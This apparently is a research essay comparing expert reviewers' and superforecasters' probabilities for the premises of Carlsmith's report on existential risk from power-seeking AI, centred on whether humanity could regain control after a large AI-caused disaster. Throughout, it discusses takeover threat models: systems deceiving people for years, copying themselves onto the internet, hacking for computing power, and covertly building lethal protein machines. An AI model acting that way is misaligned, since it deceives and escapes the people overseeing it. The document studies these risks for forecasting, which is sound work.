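Wallace: 10% × 80% × 30% × 95% × 75% ≈ 2% (he gave no figure for the last premise)

Anonymous 1 was nearly sure that APS systems would be feasible by 2070 and thought alignment would probably be hard. This reviewer gave lower figures than Carlsmith for incentives and for the final premise, but was most optimistic about high-impact failures, which he or she put at 10 percent. The reviewer expected warning shots and corrective feedback to stop problems before they caused a trillion dollars of damage, and thought Carlsmith's comparison with climate change was misleading because far more people can emit carbon than will be able to build APS systems. The reviewer's 90 percent for the next premise, that such failures would scale to the permanent disempowerment of humanity, is consistent with the 10 percent. If warnings and feedback nearly always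 work, a trillion dollars of damage would mean that they had failed badly, and there would be little reason to expect them to start working afterwards.

Wallace's doubts concern earlier premises. He gave APS systems only a 10 percent chance of being feasible by 2070. He also suspected that understanding an AI system's goals is closely tied to understanding how to build one, so people who could build such a system could probably also understand its goals. His figures give a 2.4 percent chance that the first three premises all come true, and a 71 percent chance of disempowerment if they do.

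Lifland's figure for high-impact failures and disempowerment combined is almost the same, at 72 percent, yet his estimate of the overall risk is fifteen times Wallace's. The two men agree about what would happen if people built hard-to-align APS systems and had strong reasons to use them, but disagree about whether those conditions will be met by 2070.

### Reasons for a low figure

Aschenbrenner gave the fullest case for a low figure. He found it quite plausible that misaligned AI would do damage on the scale of climate change, but he thought people would very likely stop it from taking over the world. He put the chance of disempowerment at 20 percent.

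Aschenbrenner argued that human society already consists of agents with bad or selfish aims, and that competition keeps them in check. One of his examples of a misaligned agent was China, which has the brainpower of 1.4 billion people and the world's second-largest military. Another was Amazon, which is powerful and has different aims from everyone else, but which society more or less manages to direct towards useful ends. He wrote that APS systems would also arrive in a world full of rivals and other advanced AI. He saw two ways that competition could fail to keep them in check. One system might leap far ahead of all the others ("foom"), or many systems might deceive people in the same way for years.

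Carlsmith replied that AI systems can hold each other in check even when humans can't compete with them. He imagines a world of powerful, evenly matched systems, each trying to maximise clicks on a different website. None of them takes over, but the future is still devoted to maximising clicks. He thinks the outcome depends on whether humans, together with the tools they control, stay competitive. They might do so by building aligned systems as capable as the misaligned ones, or by relying on other advantages, such as narrow AI tools, good computer security, control of computing power and existing armies. He regards those other advantages as a temporary fix at best, because the misaligned systems would keep getting more capable. He thought this was his main disagreement with Aschenbrenner.

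Carlsmith has the stronger argument on the general point. China and Amazon are made up of people, who can resign, leak documents, refuse orders or spend their money elsewhere, and much of what keeps such institutions in check depends on those people. A misaligned AI system might depend on people far less. But Aschenbrenner also had specific defences in mind, and each has to be judged separately.

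#### Narrow AI and AI against AI

Aschenbrenner considered hacking central to any takeover, because it would give a system control of infrastructure and weapons. He expected many narrow but very advanced AI programs to guard against it. Carlsmith agreed that such defences would help a great deal if they worked, but he thought systems that plan and understand their situation might well be better at attack than narrow programs are at defence. He also thought a system could get power by persuading, paying or threatening people.

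Aschenbrenner also thought it would be fairly easy to tell one AI system to fight another, even if alignment in general is hard. The United States would build its military AI to defend against China's, and China would do the reverse, so the two systems would join forces only if something failed in an extreme way. Carlsmith doubted that a misaligned system would make a dependable soldier. By definition, such a system will try to seize power in some situations, so its owners would have to control its opportunities and incentives closely, which is much the same problem as aligning it. They would also be tempted to give it more freedom and resources so that it could win.

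Aschenbrenner found it implausible that many different systems would go wrong at once. Carlsmith answered that if nobody has worked out how to align APS systems, everyone who builds one will build a misaligned one. This explains why the systems might all be misaligned, but not why they would work together, and Carlsmith does not assume that they would. He expects that if AI progress is slow and many groups are involved, misaligned systems that aren't yet very powerful will bargain and trade with people, which he counts as a source of comfort.

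#### Computing power

Advanced AI needs a lot of computing power, which is physical and hard to hide. Aschenbrenner suggested that if a rogue system started causing serious harm, the US Navy could intercept shipments of chips and missiles could destroy the data centres. To take over, a system would need a large share of the world's computing power, and he saw no reason why people would let it have that.

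Carlsmith replied that most of the computing goes into training a system. Once trained, the system might not need a large share of the world's chips to do something very dangerous, such as designing a biological weapon. It could get computing power by hacking into other people's computers, buying time on them, or talking someone into lending them. Governments might not be sure enough of the danger to bomb anything, particularly if the system were running inside a respectable company or another state. The Navy would work well against a system that sits in a few known buildings and that everyone recognises as an enemy, but many of Carlsmith's scenarios don't meet those conditions.

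#### Deception and small seizures of power

Aschenbrenner admitted that deception was a compelling objection to his view. If AI systems behaved well for ten years while people put them in charge of everything, including the military, humanity would be in serious trouble when they stopped behaving well. But he didn't think this scenario was very likely. The systems would have to seem harmless in every test and for years of use, and the world's rival armies would all have to adopt them, since any large army that did not could still resist.

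Carlsmith said he had a different scenario in mind, in which systems take much of their power piece by piece. One might copy itself onto the internet and quietly start earning money. Another might persuade a company to do what it wants. He thought Aschenbrenner was assuming that people would reverse every seizure of power short of world takeover. Carlsmith expected that people would never reverse some of them, and that the world would live with these as ongoing problems. This disagreement is sharper than the one about ten-year conspiracies, and it is easier to imagine evidence that would settle it.

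#### How cautious people are

Aschenbrenner thought society was, if anything, much too wary of new technology. During the pandemic, American regulators paused the Johnson & Johnson vaccine over extremely rare side effects while a dangerous new variant was spreading. No country ran human challenge trials, which deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers, in 2020. He believed such trials could have brought vaccines forward by six months or more and given a country that ran them a huge advantage over its competitors. He expected people to be just as quick to shut down AI systems that misbehaved. A frightening failure might lead to a worldwide moratorium, during which researchers could use narrower AI to work on alignment.

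Carlsmith accepted that people are often cautious about new technology but pointed to gain-of-function research, in which scientists make viruses more dangerous to study them, as a counterexample. He also doubted the moratorium, because it would require a failure frightening enough for the whole world to halt a profitable and militarily useful industry, but caused by a system too weak to succeed. He suspected that few systems would fall in that range.

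Aschenbrenner says his 20 percent mostly counts disempowerment that is catastrophic. He left out cases where a "subtly misaligned" AI ends up in charge and people don't much mind, for example one that maximises GDP in a sensible way but neglects the opera. Under Carlsmith's definition, an unintended and permanent loss of power counts whether or not the result is pleasant, so Aschenbrenner's estimate would have been higher if he had used that definition.

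#### Garfinkel: 30 percent

Garfinkel found Carlsmith's discussion of correction reasonably persuasive, but he could not picture what he was forecasting. Some outcomes clearly qualify as disempowerment, such as everyone being killed or a government of AI systems that takes no input from humans. He was unsure which less dramatic outcomes would count and what would lead to them. Humans might lose control a little each year, to different systems, or they might lose it through one particular disaster. He thought this difference probably affected whether people could correct the problem in time.

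Carlsmith agreed that he should be clearer, and his reply adds detail missing from the report. He put most weight on two kinds of scenario. In one, some AI systems gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough of a lead to take control even if everyone else opposed them. In the other, misaligned systems all over the world gain power in different ways over a fairly short period, perhaps less than five years, without a coordinated rebellion. He thought slower, piecemeal losses of control were possible too, but was more optimistic that people would notice them and act together. He did not think a well-meaning AI dictator that could not be removed would be the relevant kind of disempowerment if humans remained free to direct large amounts of resources as they wished.

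Garfinkel also found it hard to judge high-impact failures and disempowerment separately. A trillion dollars of damage could mean a financial crash, a pandemic, a war or a policy that slows economic growth, and some of these would be far more alarming signs than others. He would have preferred to skip the damage estimate and estimate disempowerment directly. On his figures, that estimate is 15 percent. Carlsmith conceded the ambiguity and added a case with no damage, in which AI systems might build a thriving economy of their own and go to space long before humans could.

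Garfinkel's overall figure of 0.4 percent has more to do with the alignment difficulty step, which he put at 15 percent and called the most important point of disagreement. He argued that it is natural for a badly made plane to crash, but that no sensible way of making trousers will produce a pair that explodes. He thought it an open question whether an AI system that kills everyone is more like the crashing plane or the exploding trousers.

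#### Thorstad and Anonymous 2

Thorstad was sceptical that any disempowerment would be permanent, and his estimate for disempowerment was 0.5 percent, compared with Carlsmith's 40 percent. He also wanted a more positive argument for instrumental convergence, the claim that systems with very different goals would all find power useful. His 0.1 percent for alignment difficulty reflects that doubt and lowers his total even more. With Carlsmith's 40 percent for disempowerment, his overall risk estimate would still be only about 0.002 percent.

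A figure like Thorstad's is also hard to interpret because he thought it almost impossible that the first three premises would all hold, but had to estimate the chance of disempowerment assuming that they did and that a trillion dollars of damage had followed. If something he had given a one-in-a-thousand chance happened, he might reasonably trust his view of AI less and raise his other estimates too. His 0.5 percent makes sense if his doubt about permanence does not depend on his doubts about AI, for instance if he thinks that almost nothing in human affairs lasts forever.

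Anonymous 2 put the chance of disempowerment far below 1 percent, despite thinking high-impact failures more than 80 percent likely. This reviewer thought that people's misuse of AI could provide warning shots and give the world practice at responding before misaligned systems caused trouble. The reviewer gave no figure for alignment difficulty and put the final premise below 0.1 percent, possibly after misreading it, so it would be unwise to rely much on this answer.

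### Reasons for a figure near the middle

Levinstein, who estimated 50 percent, wanted Carlsmith to consider more fully the balance of power between aligned and misaligned AI systems, and the advantages that humans might have apart from intelligence. Either could make correction easier. He also noted that humans plan and understand what power is for but are not especially power-seeking, which is some evidence that an intelligent system need not be power-seeking either. That evidence matters less for the disempowerment step, which assumes that systems have already sought power.

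He also suggested that people may simply give AI systems power. Doing so knowingly and willingly would fall outside Carlsmith's definition, but people might not understand what the systems would do with the power. Carlsmith raised a similar possibility in his replies to Aschenbrenner, where he imagined superintelligent chimpanzees who work well for people when given the right incentives but want food and entertainment for themselves. Some people would employ the chimpanzees because they were so profitable, even knowing they would grab power if they could, and the chimpanzees might gain a lot of it without deceiving anyone. If so, catching AI systems in a lie would not be enough to prevent disempowerment.

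Tarsney also gave 50 percent, but he was more hopeful than Carlsmith that people would avoid high-impact failures. He also commented on the final premise, suggesting that in some of the worlds where AI systems take power, perhaps humans ought to have given it to them and had refused. This is a reason to doubt that disempowerment would be a catastrophe, but it doesn't change the chance of disempowerment.

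Nanda gave 63 percent for high-impact failures and 64 percent for disempowerment. He thought Carlsmith treated the decision to deploy a system too much as a rational weighing of costs and benefits and paid too little attention to bias. He also thought warning shots deserved their own premise. A separate premise would have made the reviews easier to compare, because a forecaster's beliefs about warnings affect both estimates. Suppose a forecaster thinks there is an even chance of a clear warning, and that disempowerment is 40 percent likely with one and 88 percent likely without. Her overall estimate is 64 percent, like Nanda's, but a reader who sees only that figure can't tell how much of her pessimism is about whether warnings will come and how much is about how people will respond to them.

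### Reasons for a high figure

Kokotajlo thought disempowerment very likely once high-impact failures had occurred. He observed that much of the optimism about AI depends on warning shots, or accompanies optimism about them, and that the world could fail to get suitable ones in many ways. He was also pessimistic about how well civilisation would respond. His median date for APS systems was 2030, which left much less time for preparation than Carlsmith expected. He argued that anyone who defers even a little to the most pessimistic researchers should have a fairly high estimate. For instance, giving 20 percent weight to a person who is 95 percent sure of disaster contributes 19 percentage points to the total, before counting any other view.

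Lifland, who put the chance at 80 percent, thought Carlsmith's framing made the problem look easier than it is. He borrowed the idea of a "win condition" from board games, where players often aim for a position from which they can expect to win. For AI, this would be a position where nobody is going to deploy a system that disempowers humanity. But the six premises lead a reader to ask whether some particular system, or set of systems, will take over. Lifland thought this made it very hard to account for the number of people who might build one.

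As an invented example, if twenty groups can each build a dangerous system, and each has an independent 5 percent chance of permanently losing control of it, the chance that at least one does is 64 percent (1 − 0.95²⁰). A reviewer who thinks about a typical group will focus on its 95 percent chance of keeping control. In practice the groups would not be independent, and one group's failure might prompt the others to stop, which would lower the figure, but new groups would keep arriving, which would raise it.

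Carlsmith agreed that it is important to reach a state where no one deploys such systems, and that his report could say so more clearly. He objected to defining success as a good future in general, because a forecaster would then also have to consider human misuse of AI and every other kind of catastrophe. Lifland replied that one can ask which situations would be stable enough to avoid disaster without asking which would be ideal.

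#### Soares and the narrow band

Soares expected correction to fail, both because he thought containable disasters would be rare and because he thought people would learn nothing from one if it happened.

Soares starts by distinguishing an AI system that can wipe out humanity in an afternoon from one that can make money on the stock market. He argues that the difference is mostly in the depth and quality of a system's thinking. His main example is a system that designs tiny machines out of proteins, hires people over the internet to make the ingredients, and spreads the machines silently until they can kill everyone at once. Partial understanding would be of little use, because a system that gets 90 percent of the way to a working design does not get 90 percent of the effect. He compares this to labour, saying he could do a lot with 100,000 hours of work by trained software engineers that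 he could not do with a million hours by six-year-olds.

For that reason he expects AI systems to spend very little time being able to do a trillion dollars of damage but unable to kill everyone. If researchers spend years getting from the level of a rat to the level of a monkey in some field, he says, the next jump might carry them past the danger point in a weekend. Trillion-dollar warning shots would then be rare. (He also remarks that a trillion dollars isn't so much these days and is happy to make it 10 trillion.)

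Much of his 95 percent for the disempowerment step follows from this alone. If the range in which AI is harmful but containable is very narrow, then in most worlds where it causes a trillion dollars of damage, it does so during a takeover. The figure would be high even if people were good at learning from disasters, because they would seldom have a disaster short of a takeover to learn from.

Carlsmith was not convinced that a partly working design is worth so little. He noted that the first aeroplanes flew only hundreds of feet but improved over time, and that a system almost able to build protein machines might still do impressive things. Soares agreed that it might, but said that this would not get anyone 90 percent of the way to saving the world. Carlsmith found the comparison with six-year-olds more persuasive, since one generation of AI models could differ greatly in quality from the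 next. He added that takeover stories are harder to tell without protein machines, biological weapons or almost unlimited hacking ability. Persuasion, economic success and seizing ordinary weapons seemed much weaker routes to him. Soares thought the advanced technologies, together with ones that nobody has thought of, were easily enough.

There is little evidence on either side. No one has built the machines that Soares describes, and he relies on the fact that living cells already assemble molecules with great precision. If such technology turned out to need years of laboratory work, more failures could be contained, and Soares's figure for this step should be lower. Still, Carlsmith wrote that he sympathized with the argument. He had been thinking for some time about revising his own disempowerment figure to reflect a stronger link between a trillion dollars of damage and humanity's complete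 loss of power.

#### Would people learn from a disaster?

As his second reason, Soares cites the coronavirus pandemic, which he calls a 10-trillion-dollar warning shot about biological risk. He predicted that the world would not end gain-of-function research even after the pandemic. The research has dubious benefits in his view, and only a handful of academics defend it. AI has visible benefits and enormous businesses behind it, so he expected the world to do even worse at restraining it. If an AI system failed, he expected companies to say that it was just too stupid and build a cleverer one.

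Carlsmith found the gain-of-function comparison fairly compelling, but he noted that the nuclear accidents at Chernobyl and Three Mile Island provoked a strong reaction despite doing far less damage than the pandemic. He also described a disaster that he thought would change minds, in which a rogue AI crashes the financial system and releases a biological weapon that kills 50 million people, and the world regains control only by turning off the internet and destroying huge numbers of computers. He did not believe that people would respond by simply building a smarter system. He could readily imagine bans on research, and states threatening to bomb each other's largest computing centres.

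Soares agreed that a disaster of that kind might be enough to change things, but he didn't think it would happen, since it requires a system strong enough to kill 50 million people and too weak to disempower humanity. So the two men disagree less about human nature than one would expect from their estimates, and their disagreement comes from how long they think AI systems will remain in the dangerous but containable range. When Aschenbrenner hoped for a moratorium after a frightening failure, Carlsmith warned him that the range might be narrow, and when Soares said it was narrow, Carlsmith described a disaster that falls inside it. Carlsmith's own estimate is between theirs, as one would expect from someone who takes both possibilities seriously.

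Aschenbrenner and Soares cite the same pandemic for opposite conclusions, but their examples can both be right. Regulators were very cautious about vaccines, which could not be sold without their approval, while research on dangerous viruses continued in many laboratories that no single authority controlled. Whether AI is more like the vaccines or the virus research depends on whether some authority can stop a system before anyone uses it, in every country able to build one.

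These disagreements come from different views of how competent the world is. Soares expected the arrival of dangerous AI to look more like *Catch-22*, where everyone is fumbling, than *Saving Private Ryan*, where people carry out a clear purpose with honour. Carlsmith thought the world was somewhat more competent than that. He added that incompetence can sometimes help, as when people are suspicious of a strange new technology or overreact to a small accident.

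### What they have said since

Garfinkel later wrote that the 0.4 percent implied by his answers surprised him. Before multiplying them, he would have predicted closer to a couple of percent. He did not say which of the six figures he would raise, so his 30 percent for disempowerment is unchanged.

Kokotajlo's six figures multiply to about 44 percent, but he put the overall risk at 65 percent, explaining that he distrusted multiplying steps, a worry Soares shares. Soares's quick figures come to 69 percent for the six steps and 77 percent for his three-step version, and he thought the true figure was higher than either. Lifland estimated the risk at 30 percent on the six premises, and at roughly 35 to 40 percent for the broader category of any existential catastrophe caused by AI.

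In 2024, Thorstad criticized the mathematical theorems about power-seeking. This criticism supports his low estimate for alignment difficulty more than his low estimate for disempowerment, because the disempowerment estimate already assumes that AI seeks power.

Carlsmith told Soares that he had been considering raising his estimate for the disempowerment step above 40 percent. This makes it more likely that the step accounts for part of the unexplained rise in his total in May 2022.

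## What superforecasters estimated after reading the report

Open Philanthropy chose its first reviewers partly for their existing views on AI risk. For a second set of reviews, it recommended a $231,000 contract with Good Judgment, a company that works with superforecasters, who are people with an unusually accurate record in forecasting tournaments. The superforecasters reviewed Carlsmith's report and gave their own probabilities for his six premises. The FTX Future Fund, a grant-maker tied to the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, had started the project in 2022, and Open Philanthropy took over the funding after FTX collapsed. The superforecasters' final median for the disempowerment step was 5 percent, an eighth of Carlsmith's figure.

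### How the forecasters worked

In September 2022, 21 superforecasters, each working alone, completed a survey very similar to the one that Aschenbrenner and the other invited reviewers had filled in. It included an additional question about whether multiplying the probabilities of so many steps makes the result too low. Good Judgment listed ten of the superforecasters as AI experts and eleven as non-experts. Seventeen of the 21 agreed to publish their written reviews.

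Good Judgment then posted the questions on a platform where the superforecasters could work as a team, challenge each other and change their answers. Some superforecasters who had not taken part in the first round also added forecasts. In May 2023 everyone had a last chance to update their forecasts, and Good Judgment took the median of the latest ones.

| Premise | Carlsmith, April 2021 | Superforecasters working alone, September 2022 | Superforecasters after discussion, May 2023 |
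|---|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| Incentives | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Alignment difficulty | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| High-impact failures | 65% | 30% | 25% |
| Disempowerment | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| Catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| *Existential catastrophe by 2070* | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The superforecasters gave their figures in the last row as answers to a separate question.

### Agreement about the damage, disagreement about what follows

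The panel's figures for the first three premises multiply to about 42 percent (0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58), twice Carlsmith's 21 percent. Its figures for the last two steps multiply to 1.25 percent (0.25 × 0.05), about a twentieth of his 26 percent.

These differences partly cancel, because the panel thought dangerous systems were more likely to exist but less likely to do great harm. Multiplying the first four figures gives the chance that misaligned systems do a trillion dollars of damage by 2070, which is about 10 percent for the panel and 13.5 percent for Carlsmith. With the fifth premise included, the chance of permanent disempowerment by 2070 is about 0.5 percent on the panel's medians and 5.4 percent on Carlsmith's estimates. Nearly all of that tenfold gap comes from the disempowerment step, so the main disagreement is about whether people could recover control after such a disaster.

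The superforecasters also differed from the invited reviewers, whose median for disempowerment was 50 percent. Five of the eleven reviewers who gave separate figures for the last two steps had a product above Carlsmith's 26 percent. In the first round, before any discussion, the highest product among the 21 superforecasters was 21 percent, and the median was 1.6 percent. The superforecasters had all been asked to review a report that argues for 40 percent on disempowerment, so any influence from its figures was probably upward.

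### The first round

The median first-round estimate of the chance of disempowerment was 13.5 percent, but few of the 21 forecasters were close to it. Seven put the chance at 1 percent or less, nine put it at 20 percent or more, and five were in between.

The spreadsheet of individual answers also makes it possible to compare the AI experts with the others. These are the medians for each group, leaving out answers that were not a single number:

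| Premise | AI experts | Non-experts |
|---|---|---|
| Timelines | 75% | 60% |
| Incentives | 89.5% | 82% |
| Alignment difficulty | 65% | 40% |
| High-impact failures | 13.5% | 40% |
| Disempowerment | 13.5% | 15% |
| Catastrophe | 20% | 96.5% |
| *Existential catastrophe by 2070* | 0.15% | 0.35% |

The AI experts and the non-experts gave similar figures for disempowerment. (Counting one non-expert's answer of "less than .5%" lowers the non-expert median to 10 percent.) But the AI experts thought alignment was more likely to be hard, and misaligned systems much less likely to do a trillion dollars of damage. Multiplying each person's figures for the last two steps and then taking the median gives about 0.7 percent for the AI experts and 5 percent for the non-experts. Each group had only ten or eleven people, so replacing two or three of them could change these numbers a lot. Still, the results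 count against the idea that the panel's figures were low because most of its members knew little about AI.

The final premise is that the permanent disempowerment of roughly all humans would be an existential catastrophe. Oddly, six of the ten AI experts gave this a probability of 20 percent or less, while most of the non-experts gave it 95 percent or higher. Some of the experts may have expected AI systems to run the world well. Others may have misunderstood the question, which would also affect how to interpret their disempowerment estimates.

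Two of the AI experts seem to have estimated the chance of each event without assuming that the earlier premises were true. AI Expert 9 gave 40 percent for high-impact failures, 15 percent for disempowerment, 10 percent for catastrophe and 15 percent for the overall risk. If this expert's figures for the six premises were conditional, the overall risk would be their product, about 0.4 percent. AI Expert 4 gave 7, 5 and 6 percent for the same three premises and 5 percent overall, but this expert's six figures multiply to less than 0.01 percent. If both gave unconditional probabilities, their conditional figures for disempowerment would be about 38 percent (15 / 40) for Expert 9 and 71 percent (5 / 7) for Expert 4.

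Those two corrections would raise the first-round median for disempowerment from 13.5 to 20 percent. That is still half of Carlsmith's figure, so misread questions probably don't explain most of the difference. The spreadsheet has no individual answers from May 2023, so the same check isn't possible for the final figure of 5 percent.

Carlsmith made some small changes to the data. AI Expert 10 had answered every question twice, using two definitions of strategic awareness, so Carlsmith averaged each pair of answers. Good Judgment had recorded several of Non-expert 8's answers as 0.01 percent, and Carlsmith replaced them with vaguer ones that he thought fitted the written review better.

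### What could justify a low figure

The estimates for high-impact failures help explain the estimates for disempowerment. AI Expert 1 gave a 37.5 percent chance of a trillion dollars of damage and a 0.1 percent chance of disempowerment after it. Non-expert 3 gave 60 percent and 1 percent. Both thought serious accidents fairly likely but were nearly certain that humanity would survive them with its power intact. Aschenbrenner's expectation that rival states and companies would shut down a dangerous system supports this kind of view, as does Thorstad's doubt that any loss of power would be permanent.

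Other forecasters doubted both steps. AI Expert 8 was certain that alignment would be hard, but put the chance of high-impact failures at 0.001 percent and of disempowerment at 1 percent. The 0.001 percent is hard to defend because it allows for failure in only one of every 100,000 worlds where the first three premises hold, even if someone could reasonably expect caution to prevent a disaster in nearly all of them.

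The 2070 deadline could also lower the disempowerment figure. The superforecasters put the chance of artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that matches people across most kinds of work, at 12 percent by 2043 and 40 percent by 2070. If the most capable systems arrive in the 2060s, there may be too little time for a takeover before the deadline.

A related reason is that APS systems may be fairly weak. The panel gave an 80 percent chance of APS systems by 2070, twice its figure for AGI. If every AGI would also be an APS system, at least half of the scenarios with APS systems by 2070 would have no AGI by then. Damage from a weaker system is easier to contain. Suppose AGI exists in half of the scenarios where AI has done a trillion dollars of damage, and that only AGI could disempower humanity. Then a 5 percent chance of disempowerment across those scenarios would mean a 10 percent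 chance in the ones with AGI. The real adjustment could be smaller, because AGI is probably more common in scenarios where AI has done that much damage.

Base rates (how often similar things have happened before) may also have influenced the panel. One critic who has discussed AI with some superforecasters says the main arguments were about base rates, such as how rarely new technologies cause extinction. The critic thinks this is the wrong base rate because AI is more like a new intelligent species than a normal technology. The choice of comparison matters a great deal for the disempowerment step. The record of recovery from trillion-dollar disasters supports a low estimate, but none of those disasters involved an opponent that plans better than people do.

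### The forecasters who went higher

Only three people in the first round put disempowerment as high as Carlsmith did. AI Expert 3 gave it 70 percent, AI Expert 6 gave it 50 and Non-expert 2 gave it 40. Their other estimates had little in common. AI Expert 3 put high-impact failures at 30 percent and the final premise at 98, and ended with an overall risk of 7.7 percent, higher than Carlsmith's original 5. AI Expert 6 put high-impact failures at only 2 percent, so the overall risk was 0.04 percent. AI Expert 6's estimates resemble the view of the anonymous reviewer who expected warnings to prevent a disaster but saw little hope if they failed. Non-expert 2 doubted that APS systems would be possible by 2070, giving that premise 5 percent.

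AI Experts 3 and 6 gave the two highest figures but declined to publish their reviews, so their reasons are not public. The published reviews therefore leave out some of the arguments for a figure above the median.

The people with the highest overall estimates gave more moderate figures for disempowerment. Non-expert 6 was certain that alignment would be hard and that misaligned systems would then do a trillion dollars of damage, but thought people would keep control in 80 percent of cases, which put the overall risk at 12 percent. AI Expert 9 gave the highest estimate, 15 percent, though it doesn't match that person's figures for the individual steps.

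The median for disempowerment fell from 13.5 to 5 percent between the rounds. The median for the last two steps multiplied together fell from about 4 to 1.25 percent. Discussion on the platform may have persuaded people to lower their figures, but new forecasters had also joined, and there had been eight months of news about AI. The forecasters' figures for timelines, incentives and alignment difficulty rose, so they did not become less worried about everything.

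### Why the medians do not multiply to 1 percent

The six final medians give a much lower overall risk than the panel's direct answer:

0.80 × 0.90 × 0.58 × 0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40 ≈ 0.002, or 0.2 percent

The direct median was 1 percent, about five times as high. Medians can differ in this way even when each forecaster's own estimates are consistent.

In an invented example, three forecasters estimate the chance of each of two steps. The first gives the steps 5 percent and 100 percent, the second gives them 100 percent and 5 percent, and the third gives both 5 percent. The median for each step is 5 percent, and multiplying the medians gives 0.25 percent, which matches the third forecaster's estimate that both steps happen. But the first two forecasters each put that chance at 5 percent, so the median of the three overall estimates is 5 percent.

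In the first round, the discrepancy went the other way. The medians from that round multiply to about 0.9 percent, while the median overall estimate was 0.3 percent. Between the rounds, the product fell to about a quarter of what it had been and the median overall estimate more than tripled, so whether the panel appears to have become more or less worried depends on which figure is used.

Inconsistent answers probably contributed as well. AI Experts 4 and 9 gave overall figures far above what their steps implied, and a few such answers can raise the overall median without much effect on the product of the step medians. Some forecasters may also have reconsidered their overall estimates without changing their steps. The direct 1 percent is the better measure of the panel's view of the total risk, because each forecaster could judge that risk as a whole. Forecasters weren't asked directly about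 the last two steps combined, so the 1.25 percent for those steps is a product of medians and could be wrong by a similar factor.

### The 6 percent answer

Good Judgment also asked the superforecasters a question that skipped the six premises. If AGI exists by 2070, will humanity go extinct or have its future potential drastically curtailed by 2200 because of loss of control of AGI? The final median was 6 percent. With the panel's 40 percent for AGI by 2070, that comes to:

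0.40 × 0.06 = 2.4 percent

This is more than twice the panel's direct answer to Carlsmith's version and over ten times the product of its medians.

The later deadline is one reason to expect a higher figure. Based on the panel's medians, 70 percent of the chance of AGI by 2070 falls after 2043 (0.28 / 0.40). If AGI arrives by 2070, it will therefore probably have existed for less than 27 years by Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. A deadline of 2200 leaves at least 130 years after AGI arrives in which people could lose control.

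The question's wording is also broader. It does not require a strong incentive to build the systems, a difficult alignment problem or a trillion dollars of damage, and "loss of control" could cover failures in which the AI never seeks power. However, the question assumes AGI, which the panel evidently considered harder to achieve than an APS system, and it includes cases where alignment turns out to be easy.

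A rough calculation suggests that these differences matter for the last steps. Suppose that a catastrophe from AGI would happen only if the incentives and alignment premises were true, and that the panel's figures for those premises apply to AGI too. The chance of catastrophe by 2200 given those premises would then be:

0.06 / (0.90 × 0.58) ≈ 11.5 percent

The panel's figures for the last three steps in Carlsmith's version multiply to 0.5 percent (0.25 × 0.05 × 0.40). Raising the disempowerment figure alone could not close this gap, because even at 100 percent the product would be only 10 percent. So someone who accepts both sets of answers must also think that high-impact failures are more likely by 2200, that disempowerment has more than a 40 percent chance of being a catastrophe, or that AGI could cause a catastrophe in other ways. It would therefore be a mistake to read the panel's 5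 percent as its estimate of the chance that humanity would ever lose control after such a disaster.

Carlsmith accepted that the timelines estimates of 80 percent for APS systems and 40 percent for AGI could both be right, since the definitions differ, but he questioned whether that difference justified such a large gap. *Summary of posts on XPT forecasts on AI risk and timelines* reports that another panel of superforecasters, in the separate Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, gave only 13 percent for AGI by 2070, under yet another definition. AGI estimates from different panels should therefore be presented with their definitions.

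### Carlsmith's response

Carlsmith lowered his estimate of the risk a little after seeing the results. He did not publish a revised number for disempowerment or for any other step.

He gave three reasons for keeping the change small. The written arguments he had read so far had not persuaded him much. He was unsure how far to defer to the numbers alone when the arguments did not persuade him, particularly on long-term questions, where superforecasters have less of a track record. He had also already allowed for some disagreement, because he knew that many thoughtful people considered the risk lower than he did.

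The third reason has a limit, which Carlsmith recognised. If higher numbers from the superforecasters would have made him more worried, then lower ones must make him at least a little less worried. Suppose that, before seeing the results, he puts the risk at 10 percent and thinks there is a 70 percent chance that the panel will come out lower than he does. He would move to 14 percent if it came out higher. To be consistent, his estimate after a low result, *x*, must satisfy:

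0.70 × *x* + 0.30 × 14 = 10

This gives about 8.3 percent. If he had been 90 percent sure of a low result, he would need to move only to about 9.6 percent. These numbers are invented, since Carlsmith didn't forecast the panel's answer, but he thought he would have considered a lower result more likely. The example shows why someone who expects a large disagreement may need to change their estimate only slightly when it occurs.

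Carlsmith also considered the result alongside other outside evidence. Financial markets and the views of academic economists seemed to reflect less confidence than he had that AI would cause explosive economic growth. All of this made him somewhat more sceptical of his own view.

Carlsmith was especially reluctant to defer to the superforecasters on the final premise, which he regards as substantially a matter of philosophy and ethics. A record of predicting elections and wars gives no obvious authority on such questions. That is a good reason to set aside the panel's 40 percent, but replacing it with Carlsmith's 95 percent only raises the product of the panel's medians to about 0.5 percent, a tenth of his total.

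The first reason is the most doubtful, as Carlsmith partly acknowledged. Most disagreement about AI risk is over how much weight to give familiar considerations, and he thought good forecasters might have their biggest advantage there. They may weigh the evidence well without being able to explain their weights in a written review. If so, finding few persuasive new arguments in the reviews is weaker evidence against their estimates than it seems.

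### What a forecasting record shows here

The reputation of superforecasters comes largely from a tournament run by IARPA, a research agency for the American intelligence services. Kokotajlo (2019), in *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project*, describes the questions as mostly geopolitical, with answers due in a month to a year. The organisers chose questions whose reasonable answers lay between 10 and 90 percent. (Kokotajlo was later one of the invited reviewers.)

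That record is good evidence that superforecasters can judge uncertain events in the near future, but much weaker evidence that they can judge small probabilities. Many of the first-round figures were below 1 percent, and people rarely get enough feedback to learn the difference between 1 percent and 0.1 percent. If a forecaster says 0.1 percent when the true chance is 1 percent, the event will still happen only about once in every hundred questions.

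The best reason to trust the panel on disempowerment is that this step involves a lot of geopolitics, which is closer to superforecasters' usual subjects than the difficulty of alignment is. No other group has a proven record across AI, regulation and international conflict. So the fact that most of the panel's members don't build AI systems is not a good enough reason to dismiss its 5 percent estimate.

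But the step also depends on how capable the misaligned systems would be. Skill at forecasting wars helps little in judging Soares's claim that AI would pass quickly through the range where it is dangerous but containable. Critics of deferring to superforecasters also point out that these forecasters have repeatedly underestimated progress on AI benchmarks, which are standard tests of what AI systems can do. Someone who underestimates how fast AI improves is likely to overestimate how long people would have to respond, so these errors are relevant even if test scores are a poor guide to effects on the world, as a defender of the panel could argue. *The Extinction Tournament*, an essay about the other tournament, notes that superforecasters and specialists agreed more closely on risks with past data than on unprecedented ones.

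A former employee of the forecasting platform Metaculus has also complained that many professional forecasters know almost nothing about the arguments for AI risk and have little interest in them. That criticism applies less here, because Good Judgment commissioned its forecasters to review a long report on those arguments.

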